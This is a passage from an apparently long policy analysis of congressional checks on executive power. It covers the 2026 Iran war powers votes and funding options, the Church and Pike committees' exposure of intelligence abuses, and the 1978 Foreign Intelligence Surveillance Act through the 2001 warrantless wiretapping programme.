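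On 23 June the Senate adopted the House's resolution, with Cassidy and three other Republicans in favour. For the first time since 1973, both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces by concurrent resolution. Whether the measure would reach a Senate vote had been uncertain. The House had passed three earlier concurrent resolutions for the withdrawal of troops, on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020, and none had left the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Under the 1973 rules the committee "shall" report such a measure within 15 days, but senators have no clear means of forcing it to.

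The majority lasted a day. Trump berated Republican senators at a closed lunch on 24 June, and some then switched their votes on a separate measure. The joint resolution that the Senate had advanced in May also stalled after the meeting, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. Unlike the concurrent resolution, it would have forced Trump to accept a binding law or veto it.

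The table gives the main votes from May onwards. The July figures come from *Is Congress Now Irrelevant on Issues of War and Peace?* (2026), and the House's September count comes from Frudd's *Senate Kills House-Passed Resolution To End Iran War As Tillis Flips* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Chamber | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Senate | Motion to take S.J.Res. 185 out of committee | Passed, 50–47 |
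| 3 June | House | H.Con.Res. 86 | Passed, 215–208 |
| 23 June | Senate | The House's concurrent resolution | Passed, with four Republicans in favour |
| Late July | Senate | War powers measure | Failed, 47–49 |
| July | House | Another resolution against the war | Passed, 214–208 |
| 30 July | Senate | War powers measure | Failed, 49–50 |
| September | House | H.Con.Res. 93 | Passed, 220–204 |
| 24 September | Senate | Another House-passed resolution | Failed, 49–50 |
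| 19 November | Senate | H.Con.Res. 93 | Failed, 48–51 |

The November vote came after elections in which the Republicans lost both chambers, a defeat that Vice President JD Vance blamed on the war. Even so, Senate opposition to the war shrank. Cassidy had already switched sides by September, and Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had voted for the September resolution, voted against this one. He told CBS News that the measure would never reach Trump's desk, called it "just a statement from Congress" and said he had already made his own statement. Since *Chadha*, senators can treat a concurrent resolution as an expression of opinion, which they have little reason to repeat.

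Most Republicans opposed the resolutions on their merits. Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana called the conflict "a war of necessity". FDD Action objected that a broad prohibition does not distinguish an offensive campaign from routine defence, and it urged Congress to consider an authorisation that defines the mission. The texts of May and June partly met this objection. H.Con.Res. 86 exempted forces needed to defend the United States or an ally from imminent attack, and S.J.Res. 185 allowed intelligence work and the interception of Iranian retaliation. But a president could use a defensive exception to keep bombing while claiming to obey the resolution. When American forces struck Iran's Qeshm Island in November, Washington described the strikes as defensive, according to *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump's authority to launch further Iran strikes* (Weiss, 2026).

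Members of Congress had introduced 89 withdrawal resolutions since *Chadha* in 1983 and forced votes on 45 of them, according to Lebanon24's *صلاحيات الحرب*, an Arabic summary of a November article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication. The war with Iran accounted for 39 of the resolutions and 15 of the votes. Members introduced 73 of the 89 resolutions during Trump's two terms.

### What the June resolution did in law

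Trump ignored the June resolution, and the White House argued that the procedure behind it was invalid. Most lawyers agree that the procedure is invalid, because section 5(c) lets Congress require the president to withdraw forces without presenting the measure to him for signature or veto, which *Chadha* appears to rule out.

But the Supreme Court has never ruled on section 5(c), as Jacobin's *The US House Is Trying to Stop Donald Trump’s War on Iran* (2026) points out, and some scholars doubt that *Chadha* applies to it. In *Chadha*, the House was overruling the attorney general's use of a power that Congress had granted by statute. The War Powers Resolution gives the president no power to make war, so one can argue that a vote under section 5(c) does not interfere with anything Congress granted and only confirms that Congress has not given the consent the Constitution requires. Senator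 Tim Kaine of Virginia, who led the Democrats' efforts in the Senate, made a similar point in November: "The president can't veto the Constitution." Just Security adds that the usual reading inverts the Constitution's design, because a president should need a majority of Congress to start a war, but Congress now needs two-thirds of each chamber to stop one.

This defence of section 5(c) works best in cases where Congress should not have needed the section. If the president never had authority for the war, he already had a duty to stop, and the concurrent resolution adds nothing to that duty. If he had some authority, such as the power to repel an attack, a resolution that takes it away changes his legal position, and under *Chadha* only a law can do that.

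Anderson makes a more modest argument that does not depend on section 5(c) being valid. The executive branch bases much of its claim that it can wage war alone on Congress's long acquiescence. The executive branch's argument draws on *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote there that a long, unbroken practice which Congress knew about and never questioned could help define the president's powers. Short of passing a law, a resolution passed by both chambers is about the clearest way Congress can question a practice.

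Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the same case supports this conclusion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's "expressed or implied will". Congress can imply its will without passing a statute. Anderson also observes that the executive branch has cited non-binding resolutions as evidence of Congress's support when they agreed with the president. Government lawyers would struggle to argue that such resolutions count only when they are favourable.

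He suggests that a concurrent resolution might even carry more weight in court than a vetoed joint resolution, which remains a failed bill, because both chambers have formally adopted the concurrent resolution. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) took a firmer line in July in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, arguing that Trump had again disregarded constitutional limits on war by defying Congress.

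The later votes weaken this argument but do not refute it. Government lawyers can now say that the Senate declined in July, September and November to repeat its June direction. But none of those votes authorised the war, and under section 5(b) an operation without authorisation must end after 60 days even if Congress does nothing.

### Who could take the president to court

The June resolution may have made it easier for a court to hear a case. In earlier disputes, judges had declined to act partly because Congress as a body had not opposed the president. Anderson adds that in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) the Supreme Court told judges to decide whether a president has violated a statute, even in foreign affairs. That narrows the "political question" doctrine, under which courts leave certain matters to Congress and the president. The doctrine had helped defeat several earlier war powers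 suits.

Standing remains a problem. Individual members of Congress generally cannot sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. Service members have a better claim, and during the Vietnam War courts consistently let those facing deployment challenge the war's legality. NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, sued in 2026. To have standing, an advocacy group must show a concrete injury to itself or its members.

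A chamber of Congress might have standing to sue where its individual members do not. It could argue that a majority would have voted down an authorisation if Trump had asked for one, and that by not asking he deprived that majority of its vote. Neither chamber had produced a majority against the war when Anderson set out this theory on 8 May, but both had by the end of June. He proposed that the two chambers use a concurrent resolution to authorise a lawsuit in Congress's name, which Congress as a whole had never done.

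Representative Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters on 23 July that he would force a vote on suing the administration for ignoring the June resolution (Common Dreams, 2026). Meeks and Representative John Larson have also proposed legislation to let Congress sue as an institution. In November the War on the Rocks article still listed this among the steps Congress could take. A suit would at least give the Supreme Court a chance to rule on section 5(c), but the Court might rule against Congress and remove any doubt that still works in Congress's favour.

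### Conditions on money

After the defeat of 19 November, Kaine said that Congress could not make a president follow the law if he meant to break it, and that Democrats were considering conditions on the next spending bill. The government's temporary funding runs out on 11 December. A new stopgap bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans cannot pass it alone. The Cato Institute's *The Goldilocks Moment to End the Iran War* therefore urged Democrats to demand a ban on war funding in return for their votes.

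The model is the Case–Church amendment of 1973, which Congress attached to a stopgap bill to keep American forces from returning to the war in Vietnam. It covered unspent money that Congress had already provided, as well as new money. Without such a clause, the Pentagon could keep fighting on existing funds. Cato's version would also pay for protecting troops while they leave and let the parties negotiate an end date.

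A vote on funding the war also has legal consequences. In 2000, OLC argued that Congress had authorised the Kosovo campaign by passing a law to fund it. The administration has asked for about $67 billion for the Iran war, and if Congress provided it without conditions, government lawyers could make the same argument. If Congress refused, the administration would have neither the money nor that argument. Senator Patty Murray of Washington, the senior Democrat on the committee that writes spending bills, has promised that a Democratic Congress will refuse the request.

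The Conversation's *How Democrats could stop Trump’s war in Iran* notes that Trump could veto a bill with a funding ban, but the veto would also block military pay. He might still veto it, as President George W. Bush did in 2007 when a Democratic Congress attached a timetable for withdrawal from Iraq to a war-funding bill. Congress then provided the money without the timetable. Members are reluctant to let voters think that they have abandoned troops in the field or shut down the government. The War on the Rocks article gives a less flattering explanation for Congress's restraint, arguing that both parties want to preserve American dominance abroad, so they tolerate presidents who fight without permission and resist those who try to withdraw, as when Congress obstructed troop reductions in Afghanistan, Syria, South Korea and Germany.

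By late November, the approaching deadline had prompted Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and others to demand a funding ban, but there was no agreement on one. CBS News' *Democrats want to force Trump to end the Iran war* reported that the exact plan was unclear. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, had introduced another concurrent resolution, H.Con.Res. 126, and hoped to force a House vote in mid-December, according to Glenn (2026), in *Thomas Massie Vows to Force Another Vote to End Iran War*. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War*, calculates that they will still lack the votes to end a filibuster or override a veto. They will need some Republican support and a bill that Trump wants badly enough to accept the limits attached to it.

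## The Church Committee and intelligence oversight

In January 1975 Congress knew much less about what the intelligence agencies had done inside the United States than it usually knows about a president's wars, so it responded to Seymour Hersh's report on the CIA with an inquiry before trying to write a law. On 27 January the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create a temporary committee to look for "illegal, improper, or unethical activities" by federal agencies. The committee had six Democrats and five Republicans, and was known as the Church Committee after its chairman, Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. The Senate's leaders picked members with a wide range of opinions, including the conservative Barry Goldwater.

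The committee had a year to investigate, later extended to 16 months, and a staff that peaked at 150. It interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. It held most of its hearings in private to protect intelligence sources, but in September and October 1975 it held televised hearings on a few cases, including a CIA programme on biological agents and the FBI's efforts to disrupt the civil rights and antiwar movements.

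### Bargaining over documents and secrecy

The committee could issue subpoenas, but it relied mostly on negotiation. Church and his Republican vice-chairman, John Tower of Texas, met President Ford, who promised to cooperate, but documents often came late. The most useful document was the CIA's "Family Jewels", some 800 pages in which employees had listed past abuses on the orders of an earlier director.

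L. Britt Snider, a 30-year-old lawyer on the staff, investigated the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that the Senate committees that funded the NSA had figures on its budget but nothing on oversight. The Family Jewels, which arrived in May 1975, mentioned a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams. The agency took weeks to respond to Snider's questions, then offered to brief only Church and Tower. It relented in August, after the New York Times reported that the agency had eavesdropped on Americans.

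Snider had come across SHAMROCK, a programme in which three telegraph companies gave the government copies of international telegrams from August 1945 until May 1975. The Army began the programme, and the NSA, created in 1952, later took it over. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* estimates that analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month in the programme's later years. An NSA official told Snider that in practice nobody looked at Americans' telegrams, but Louis Tordella, the agency's retired deputy director, admitted that it had sometimes used Americans' names to pick out their messages.

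The companies' lawyers had warned them in 1945 that the arrangement would be illegal in peacetime. In 1947 Defence Secretary James Forrestal assured them that they would not face prosecution, but said he could not bind his successors. The next year he quietly asked Congress to amend the Communications Act to make their cooperation clearly lawful. Neither chamber's judiciary committee sent the amendment to the floor, and the companies kept handing over telegrams for another 27 years.

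The Ford administration did not want the committee to publish any of this. The Senate had authorised the committee to release classified information by majority vote, so Ford telephoned members. Attorney General Edward Levi argued in person that naming the companies would harm national security. The committee voted to publish anyway, and on 6 November Church read the report and the companies' names into the record. Snider remembers the vote as largely on party lines. More than 20 years later, he knew of no other congressional committee that had voted to publish information over a president's claim that it was classified. Two weeks after the SHAMROCK disclosure, the committee published its report on assassination plots, again despite what the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, describes as intense White House pressure.

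### The Pike Committee

The House fared worse in a similar fight. It created its own committee in February 1975 by 286 votes to 120, under Lucien Nedzi of Michigan. In June the press revealed that the CIA's director had told Nedzi about the Family Jewels in 1973, and Nedzi's fellow Democrats revolted. The House started again in July with a new committee under Otis Pike of New York and gave it until 31 January 1976 to finish.

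Pike concentrated on what the agencies cost and how well they worked. His committee concluded that the foreign intelligence budget was three or four times larger than officials had told Congress (Haines, 1998, *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA*). Pike refused to let the CIA set terms for handling its secrets and insisted that his committee could declassify documents on its own. The administration stopped sending him documents for a time, according to the National Security Archive's *The CIA's Constitutional Crisis*.

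Going to court was risky for the White House because a ruling for Congress would also have bound later presidents. *From Otis Pike to Devin Nunes* (Unredacted, 2018) describes a compromise in which the agencies "loaned" documents to the committee, which tacitly promised to release nothing without the executive's approval. Ford then wrote to Pike on 15 January 1976 that publishing the covert action documents would make foreign governments and groups afraid to work with the United States (White House, 1976).

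On 29 January the House voted 246 to 124 to block the report. The resolution, as summarised by the vote database Voteview, barred the committee from publishing classified material unless the president certified that it would not jeopardise intelligence work. The CBS reporter Daniel Schorr passed a leaked copy to the Village Voice. He lost his job and was threatened with prosecution for contempt of Congress, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The CIA Report the President Doesn't Want You to Read*.

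Haines, writing in the CIA's own journal, puts much of the blame on Pike's combative manner and inexperienced staff, which probably did cost him support. But Haines also calls the committee's budget proposals, which included publishing each agency's total, "not wild and crazy recommendations". Pike's larger problem was that he needed the House's backing to publish, and the House preferred to leave the decision to Ford.

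### What the agencies had done

COINTELPRO, the FBI's name for its "counterintelligence program", ran from 1956 to 1971 and used methods against Americans that the bureau had developed against Soviet agents. According to the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), the FBI approved 2,370 separate actions under five programmes, aimed at the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacists, "black nationalists" and the student left. Agents contacted employers to get people fired and sent their spouses anonymous letters accusing them of adultery. They also spread false rumours that members of violent groups were police informers. When the committee asked an FBI section chief whether luck or planning explained why, as far as he knew, nobody had died from this in his area, he said that "it just happened that way, I am sure".

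FBI witnesses traced the first programme to Supreme Court rulings that had made it nearly impossible to prosecute Communist Party members. The rulings limited what the government could do openly, but there was no matching control over what it did in secret, and this helped push the FBI towards worse methods.

From late 1963 until Martin Luther King's death in 1968, the FBI tried to destroy him as a civil rights leader. Agents bugged his hotel rooms and mailed him a recording with a note that he took as a demand that he kill himself. They tried to discredit him with churches, universities, the press and foreign heads of state. The bureau also planned to promote a leader of its choice to replace him. These details come from the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the volume of its final report that covers domestic spying.

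The CIA and FBI also ran twelve mail-opening programmes between 1940 and 1973, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). The CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters from 1953 to 1973 and built an index of almost 1.5 million names. In 1970 the heads of both agencies signed a document for Nixon in which they admitted that mail opening was illegal, falsely claimed that it had stopped and proposed to resume it. Nixon approved the plan and withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA kept opening letters.

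Under MINARET, the NSA searched the international messages it intercepted for names that other agencies supplied. About 1,200 American names appeared on its civil disturbance list between 1967 and 1973, about 950 of them from the FBI. The NSA kept its own name off the resulting reports and did not file them with its other intelligence. About 2,000 reports from after 1969 survived, and the committee found no evidence in them of significant foreign support for American protesters. MINARET ended in the autumn of 1973 after Attorney General Elliot Richardson questioned its legality, less than three weeks before he resigned in the Saturday Night Massacre.

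Abroad, American officials had plotted to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of Congo. The CIA sent poison to Congo in September 1960 and used organised crime figures in its attempts on Castro. According to the Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), no foreign leader died as a result of plots that American officials had initiated. But officials had encouraged or known about coup plots that led to the deaths of Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic, Ngo Dinh Diem in South Vietnam and General René Schneider in Chile. The committee could not establish for certain whether any president had ordered the attempts on Castro and Lumumba, because officials deliberately kept presidents' approval of such operations deniable. Congress had already tried to end that practice with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of December 1974, which required the president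 to approve each covert operation personally, in a decision called a "finding".

Nixon's abuses had led to the inquiry, but the committee found political spying under every president since Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. Harry Truman received inside information on unions' negotiating plans, and Dwight Eisenhower received reports on Eleanor Roosevelt's contacts with foreign officials. John F. Kennedy's administration had the FBI wiretap a congressional aide and a law firm. Lyndon Johnson asked the FBI to check the staff of Goldwater, his opponent in 1964, who now sat on the committee. These findings made it hard to dismiss the inquiry as a Democratic attack on Nixon and suggested that electing a better president would not solve the problem.

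Other controls had also failed. People who did not know that the government was spying on them had no reason to sue, so questions of standing rarely arose. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another testified that he could not have stopped it. The FBI took the lack of disapproval as permission.

The programmes also produced little. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that only 1.3 per cent of 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a prosecution and conviction. By the time the committee reported, the agencies had ended all the main domestic programmes, most of them before the inquiry began. SHAMROCK stopped while Snider was investigating it, though an NSA official told him it ended because it yielded little. The committee itself made the abuses public and proposed 96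 changes to stop the agencies from repeating them.

### Rules, orders and statutes

Some of the reforms that followed were much easier for a later official to undo than others. The main statute to come out of the inquiry, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, dealt with wiretapping, while the other measures covered the agencies' conduct more broadly.

| Measure | Legal form | Who can change it |
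|---|---|---|
| Senate and House intelligence committees (1976, 1977) | Chamber resolutions | The chamber concerned |
| Levi's guidelines for the FBI (1976) | Attorney general's instructions | Any later attorney general |
| Ford's Executive Order 11905 (1976) | Executive order | Any later president |
| Intelligence Oversight Act (1980) | Statute | Congress, by a new law |
| Charter for the intelligence agencies | Bills of 1978 and 1980 | Never passed |

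The permanent committees gave Congress staff who could follow secret programmes from year to year. The Senate created its committee by resolution on 19 May 1976. The *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress* lists that resolution among the Senate's "non-statutory standing orders". The president could not veto it, but a resolution of one chamber cannot by itself legally require the CIA to hand anything over.

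Levi's guidelines allowed the FBI to open a full investigation of a domestic group only if specific facts suggested that the group was or might be involved in violence that broke federal law. The FBI's domestic security investigations fell from more than 20,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by late 1976, although the decline had begun before the guidelines. Ford's order of 18 February 1976 banned political assassination and limited spying on Americans. Both measures took effect quickly because neither needed a vote. They probably weakened the case for a statute, since the administration could say it had already fixed the problem.

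The Intelligence Oversight Act strengthened agencies' duty to inform Congress. It required them to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant operations they planned. The act cut the number of committees entitled to reports on covert operations from eight to two, a change the CIA wanted. It also let a president delay notice of an operation if he told the committees "in a timely fashion" and explained the delay.

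These measures did not define what the agencies could do. The NSA had no statutory charter, and its general counsel told the Church Committee that no statute limited its interception work. A charter would have set out each agency's powers and prohibitions in law. An early Senate Intelligence Committee report opened with a section on building consensus for charters, and committee members introduced a charter bill of more than 260 pages in 1978. By 1980 political support had faded, and Congress passed the short Intelligence Oversight Act instead.

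### The charge that the inquiry harmed intelligence work

In December 1975 gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, outside his home. Critics of the inquiries used his death to argue that exposure endangered American officers, although neither committee had named Welch, and both a magazine and an Athens newspaper had already identified him. Tower made a more careful objection in his separate statement. He accepted that there had been "intelligence excesses" and that oversight should grow, but warned Congress against needlessly restricting a president's discretion.

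The best evidence of harm from disclosure concerns the telegraph companies. Tordella had warned Snider that exposure would bring lawsuits and deter other companies from helping. Customers did sue, and a House subcommittee publicly berated the companies' executives. Snider, who had argued against naming the companies, wondered for a time whether the committee had "poisoned the well".

Snider later concluded that it had not. Companies kept working with the agencies, with more lawyers involved and the agreements in writing, and the NSA adopted strict rules on Americans' communications. Snider wrote this as the CIA's inspector general, so he had no obvious reason to play down damage to intelligence work. His confidence in the NSA's rules now looks less justified, because he wrote before the agency began its warrantless wiretapping in 2001. Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National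 Security State* (2019) also credits the committee with a shift from routine, illegal surveillance of citizens to surveillance as a lawful exception. That is a fair description of the late 1970s, but less so of the years after 2001.

### How officials loosened the limits

The executive branch's own rules were the first to be loosened. In 1983 Attorney General William French Smith replaced Levi's guidelines with looser ones. In 2002 John Ashcroft let agents attend public events to look for terrorism without a specific lead. In 2008 Michael Mukasey created "assessments", in which agents may use informants and physical surveillance without a factual basis for suspecting a particular person. Congress voted on none of these changes. In September 2025 President Trump ordered the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate networks behind political violence, and listed anti-capitalism and hostility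 to traditional views on family among the beliefs he said motivate it. The order is about violence, but Levi's guidelines would not have allowed a full investigation based on belief alone.

Carter replaced Ford's executive order in 1978, and Reagan replaced Carter's in 1981. Both kept a ban on assassination, though a later president could repeal it or have his lawyers interpret it narrowly.

The statutory duty to inform Congress had a mixed record in the 1980s. The House Intelligence Committee learned that the CIA was supporting the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Its chairman, Edward Boland, led Congress in restricting the aid and, in 1984, cutting it off. This is among the clearest cases of the new committees discovering and stopping a covert programme. But Reagan's staff then kept the Contras supplied through private networks and foreign donors.

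In 1985 and 1986 the administration also sold missiles to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon, and White House staff diverted some of the profits to the Contras. The CIA had helped with a shipment in November 1985 before Reagan signed any finding. He afterwards signed one intended to approve the agency's help retroactively, and his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed it. In another finding, in January 1986, Reagan directed the CIA's director not to inform Congress. Members learned of the sales almost ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine reported them.

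That December OLC advised that the word "timely" left the president almost entirely free to decide when to give notice. In 1991 Congress required findings to be in writing and barred retroactive ones, but kept the phrase "in a timely fashion." President George H.W. Bush, who had vetoed an earlier version, said he expected to give notice within a few days in most cases but reserved a constitutional right to wait longer.

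A president can also lawfully withhold information from most of the committees' members. The 1980 act lets him limit advance notice of an especially sensitive covert operation to the "Gang of Eight", which consists of each party's leader in each chamber and its senior member on each intelligence committee. They usually cannot discuss what they hear with colleagues or staff, so they can object in private but do little to build a majority against a programme. After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush's administration told only a few congressional leaders about the CIA's brutal interrogation of prisoners. It did not brief most members of the Senate committee until September 2006, on the day Bush announced the programme to the public.

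The Senate committee later spent years investigating those interrogations, using computers in a building that the CIA provided. In early 2014 CIA employees searched the drive that held the Senate staff's work to find out how the staff had obtained an internal CIA review. The CIA's director, John Brennan, at first denied it. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the drive, and Brennan apologised. The Justice Department brought no charges, and a CIA review board recommended no punishment.

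The committee still published a long summary of its findings that December. In 2015 Congress used the annual defence bill to restrict all government interrogators to methods in an Army manual. The committee had learned of the programme too late to stop it, but its work helped turn a ban that a president could revoke into a statute.

By 2026 the intelligence committees still had their legal rights to information, but partisanship had made those rights harder to use. In January 2025 House Speaker Mike Johnson removed Mike Turner, a fellow Republican, as chairman of the House committee. Turner said Johnson had cited concerns from Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, while Johnson denied that Trump had made the decision. In June the administration told Republican leaders in advance about its strikes on Iranian nuclear sites but left out the two committees' senior Democrats, Mark Warner and Jim Himes.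 After an early damage assessment leaked, officials said they would share less classified information with Congress. In October they invited only Republican senators to a briefing on the boat strikes in the Caribbean.

The 1991 law exempts traditional military activities from the rules on covert action, so these exclusions may have violated custom more than the law. When Democrats take over both intelligence committees in January 2027, the new chairmen can call hearings and issue subpoenas, but they will still depend on the agencies to reveal programmes that nobody in Congress knows to ask about.

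## The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the warrantless wiretapping of 2001–2007

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires the government to get a judge's approval before it wiretaps people inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Congress never passed a charter for the intelligence agencies, but FISA regulated one of their methods in detail. The Church Committee's findings on political spying created the demand for such a law, and a 1972 Supreme Court decision had already identified the legal gap it would fill.

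### The question that the Keith case left open

Federal prosecutors in Michigan had charged three people with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them, Plamondon, with dynamiting a CIA office in Ann Arbor. The defendants asked for any records of electronic surveillance. Attorney General John Mitchell admitted that agents had overheard Plamondon on warrantless wiretaps he had approved to protect the country from "domestic organizations". Judge Damon Keith ordered the government to disclose the conversations. The government challenged the order before the Supreme Court in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), usually called the Keith case.

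The government relied partly on the 1968 law that required warrants for wiretaps in criminal cases. That law also said that nothing in it limited the president's constitutional power to protect national security. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the court, read this clause as neutral and said it gave the president no new power. He held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, requires a warrant for domestic security wiretaps. He reasoned that investigators should not be the only judges of when to eavesdrop, especially because "domestic security" is vague enough to cover political dissent.

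The government objected that judges could not assess such threats and that court staff might leak secrets. Powell replied that if officials could not explain a threat to a judge, they might not have probable cause. He also rejected review after the fact, because courts would never see the wiretaps that led to no prosecution. Justice William Douglas cited figures collected by Senator Edward Kennedy showing that warrantless devices ran for an average of 78 to 209 days, compared with 13 days for court-approved ones.

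The court ruled without dissent on 19 June 1972, two days after the Watergate burglary. It expressed no opinion on surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. Powell suggested that Congress could set looser standards for security wiretaps than for criminal ones and send the warrant applications to a special court.

Lower courts then disagreed about whether wiretaps for foreign intelligence required a warrant. Some appeals courts said they did not, but in *Zweibon v. Mitchell* (1975) the appeals court in Washington ruled against former Attorney General John Mitchell for wiretapping the Jewish Defense League without one. The League was an American group whose actions against Soviet targets had caused diplomatic trouble. Its members had sued Mitchell for damages, so officials now had a personal reason to want clear rules.

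### One application under the 1978 act

Suppose the FBI suspects an American engineer of passing secrets to a foreign government and wants to tap her telephone. Under the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, as first passed, an officer must submit a sworn application that identifies her, sets out the evidence and names each telephone line or place to be monitored. The national security adviser, or a Senate-confirmed security or defence official designated by the president, must certify that the purpose is to obtain foreign intelligence and that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain it. The attorney general must also approve the application.

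The application then goes to one of seven district judges whom the chief justice has chosen for the FISA court, each for a single term of up to seven years. Only the government appears, so the engineer has no lawyer there. The judge must find probable cause to believe that she is an agent of a foreign power, and that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each line. For an American, "agent" covers someone who knowingly gathers intelligence in secret for a foreign power in a way that involves or "may involve" a crime. It also covers someone who engages in or prepares for sabotage or international terrorism on a foreign power's behalf. This standard is easier to meet than the one in a criminal case, where the judge needs probable cause that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit a particular crime. The judge cannot treat her as an agent solely because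 of speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects.

The judge has less say over whether the government needs the information. If the target is an American, the judge can reject the official's certification only when it is "clearly erroneous". For a foreign target, the judge mainly checks that the certification is complete. A judge who refuses an application must give written reasons. The government cannot take the same application to another judge on the court, but it can appeal to a three-judge court of review and then to the Supreme Court.

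The wiretap will also pick up the engineer's family and friends. The act therefore requires "minimisation procedures", rules that limit what the government collects and keeps about Americans and who sees it. Reports must generally omit an American's name unless a reader needs it to understand the intelligence. Agencies may keep evidence of a crime and pass it to the police. The judge approves the procedures in advance and may check later whether officials followed them. The engineer will probably learn of the wiretap only if prosecutors want to use the results against her.

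The act has different rules for less typical cases:

| Situation | Who approves | Time limit in 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected agent of a foreign power | FISA court judge | 90 days, renewable |
| Foreign government | FISA court judge | One year, renewable |
| Lines that only foreign governments use, with little chance of recording an American | Attorney general, who sends the court a sealed certificate | One year |
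| Emergency | Attorney general, who tells a judge at once and applies for an order | 24 hours |
| War that Congress has declared | President, through the attorney general | 15 days |

If the court refuses to approve an emergency wiretap, the government generally cannot use what it recorded. It can use information about Americans only if the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

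The act's definition of "electronic surveillance" excluded much of the NSA's work. It covered wiretaps on cables inside the United States if either party to the conversation was in the country. It covered radio signals, which then included many international calls sent by satellite, only if everyone on the call was in the United States or the NSA was deliberately targeting a known American there. As international calls moved to undersea cables, more of them came under the warrant requirement, and intelligence officials later complained that Congress had not updated the law for new technology.

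### The exclusivity clause and its penalties

Congress also tried to prevent presidents from bypassing the act. It repealed the 1968 passage on presidential power that the government had cited in the Keith case. The replacement provided that FISA and the criminal wiretap law "shall be the exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance as FISA defines it.

Anyone who intentionally conducts such surveillance under official authority "except as authorized by statute" commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The act provides a defence for an investigator who acted under a court order, but not for an official who merely followed the president's instructions. Victims can sue for at least $1,000 or $100 a day, whichever is greater. To assist with it, telephone companies must have either a court order or a written certificate from the attorney general, or certain other officials,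 stating that the law requires no warrant. Either document makes them immune from lawsuits.

### How the bill passed

In 1976, President Ford's attorney general, Edward Levi, helped write a foreign intelligence surveillance bill, which Kennedy introduced. It cleared committee but went no further. According to the law review note *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (1980), no bill on the subject reached a vote in either chamber until 1978. The 1976 bill reserved some constitutional power for a president to act outside its procedures. Kennedy's next version, introduced in May 1977 with the Carter administration's support, dropped that reservation.

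The Senate passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act by 95 to 1 on 20 April 1978. The House was far more divided. In a preliminary vote on 6 September, it accepted an amendment by Robert McClory, an Illinois Republican, to let the executive wiretap foreigners without a court order. The next day it reversed that decision by 200 to 176, according to Voteview, and then passed the bill by 246 to 128. The final compromise passed the House by 226 to 176 in October.

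The executive accepted a requirement for judicial approval, and a criminal penalty for surveillance that no statute authorised. In return it got a secret court that heard only the government, limited review of its certificates and continued freedom for most NSA interception abroad. Civil liberties groups failed to get the ordinary criminal standard they wanted for every wiretap, although the definition of an American "agent" came fairly close to it.

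Two late compromises on the act mattered after 2001. The House had proposed letting a president wiretap without warrants for a year after a declaration of war. The negotiators cut this to 15 days, which they thought would give Congress time to amend the act if the war required it. The House had also called the act's procedures the exclusive "statutory" means of wiretapping. The negotiators deleted the word "statutory", which would have left room for a separate constitutional power.

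Their report acknowledged that the Supreme Court might decide the constitutional question differently. Carter's attorney general, Griffin Bell, had told the House that the bill could not take away whatever power the Constitution gave a president. Bell said Carter was agreeing to follow the procedure, but Carter could not commit his successors to it.

### The programme that began in October 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, whether the agency could do more. Hayden said it could not under existing law, but described what would be useful and technically feasible with more authority. In October President George W. Bush authorised a programme based on Hayden's answer. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) is the main source for the programme's history. The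 inspectors general of five departments and agencies interviewed about 200 people for it.

Bush later acknowledged that the programme intercepted calls and emails between the United States and other countries, without court orders, when there was a "reasonable basis" to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. The full programme was broader than this. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which hosts a copy of the fuller report, says the programme collected the content of telephone and internet communications, location information and metadata, meaning records of who contacted whom and when.

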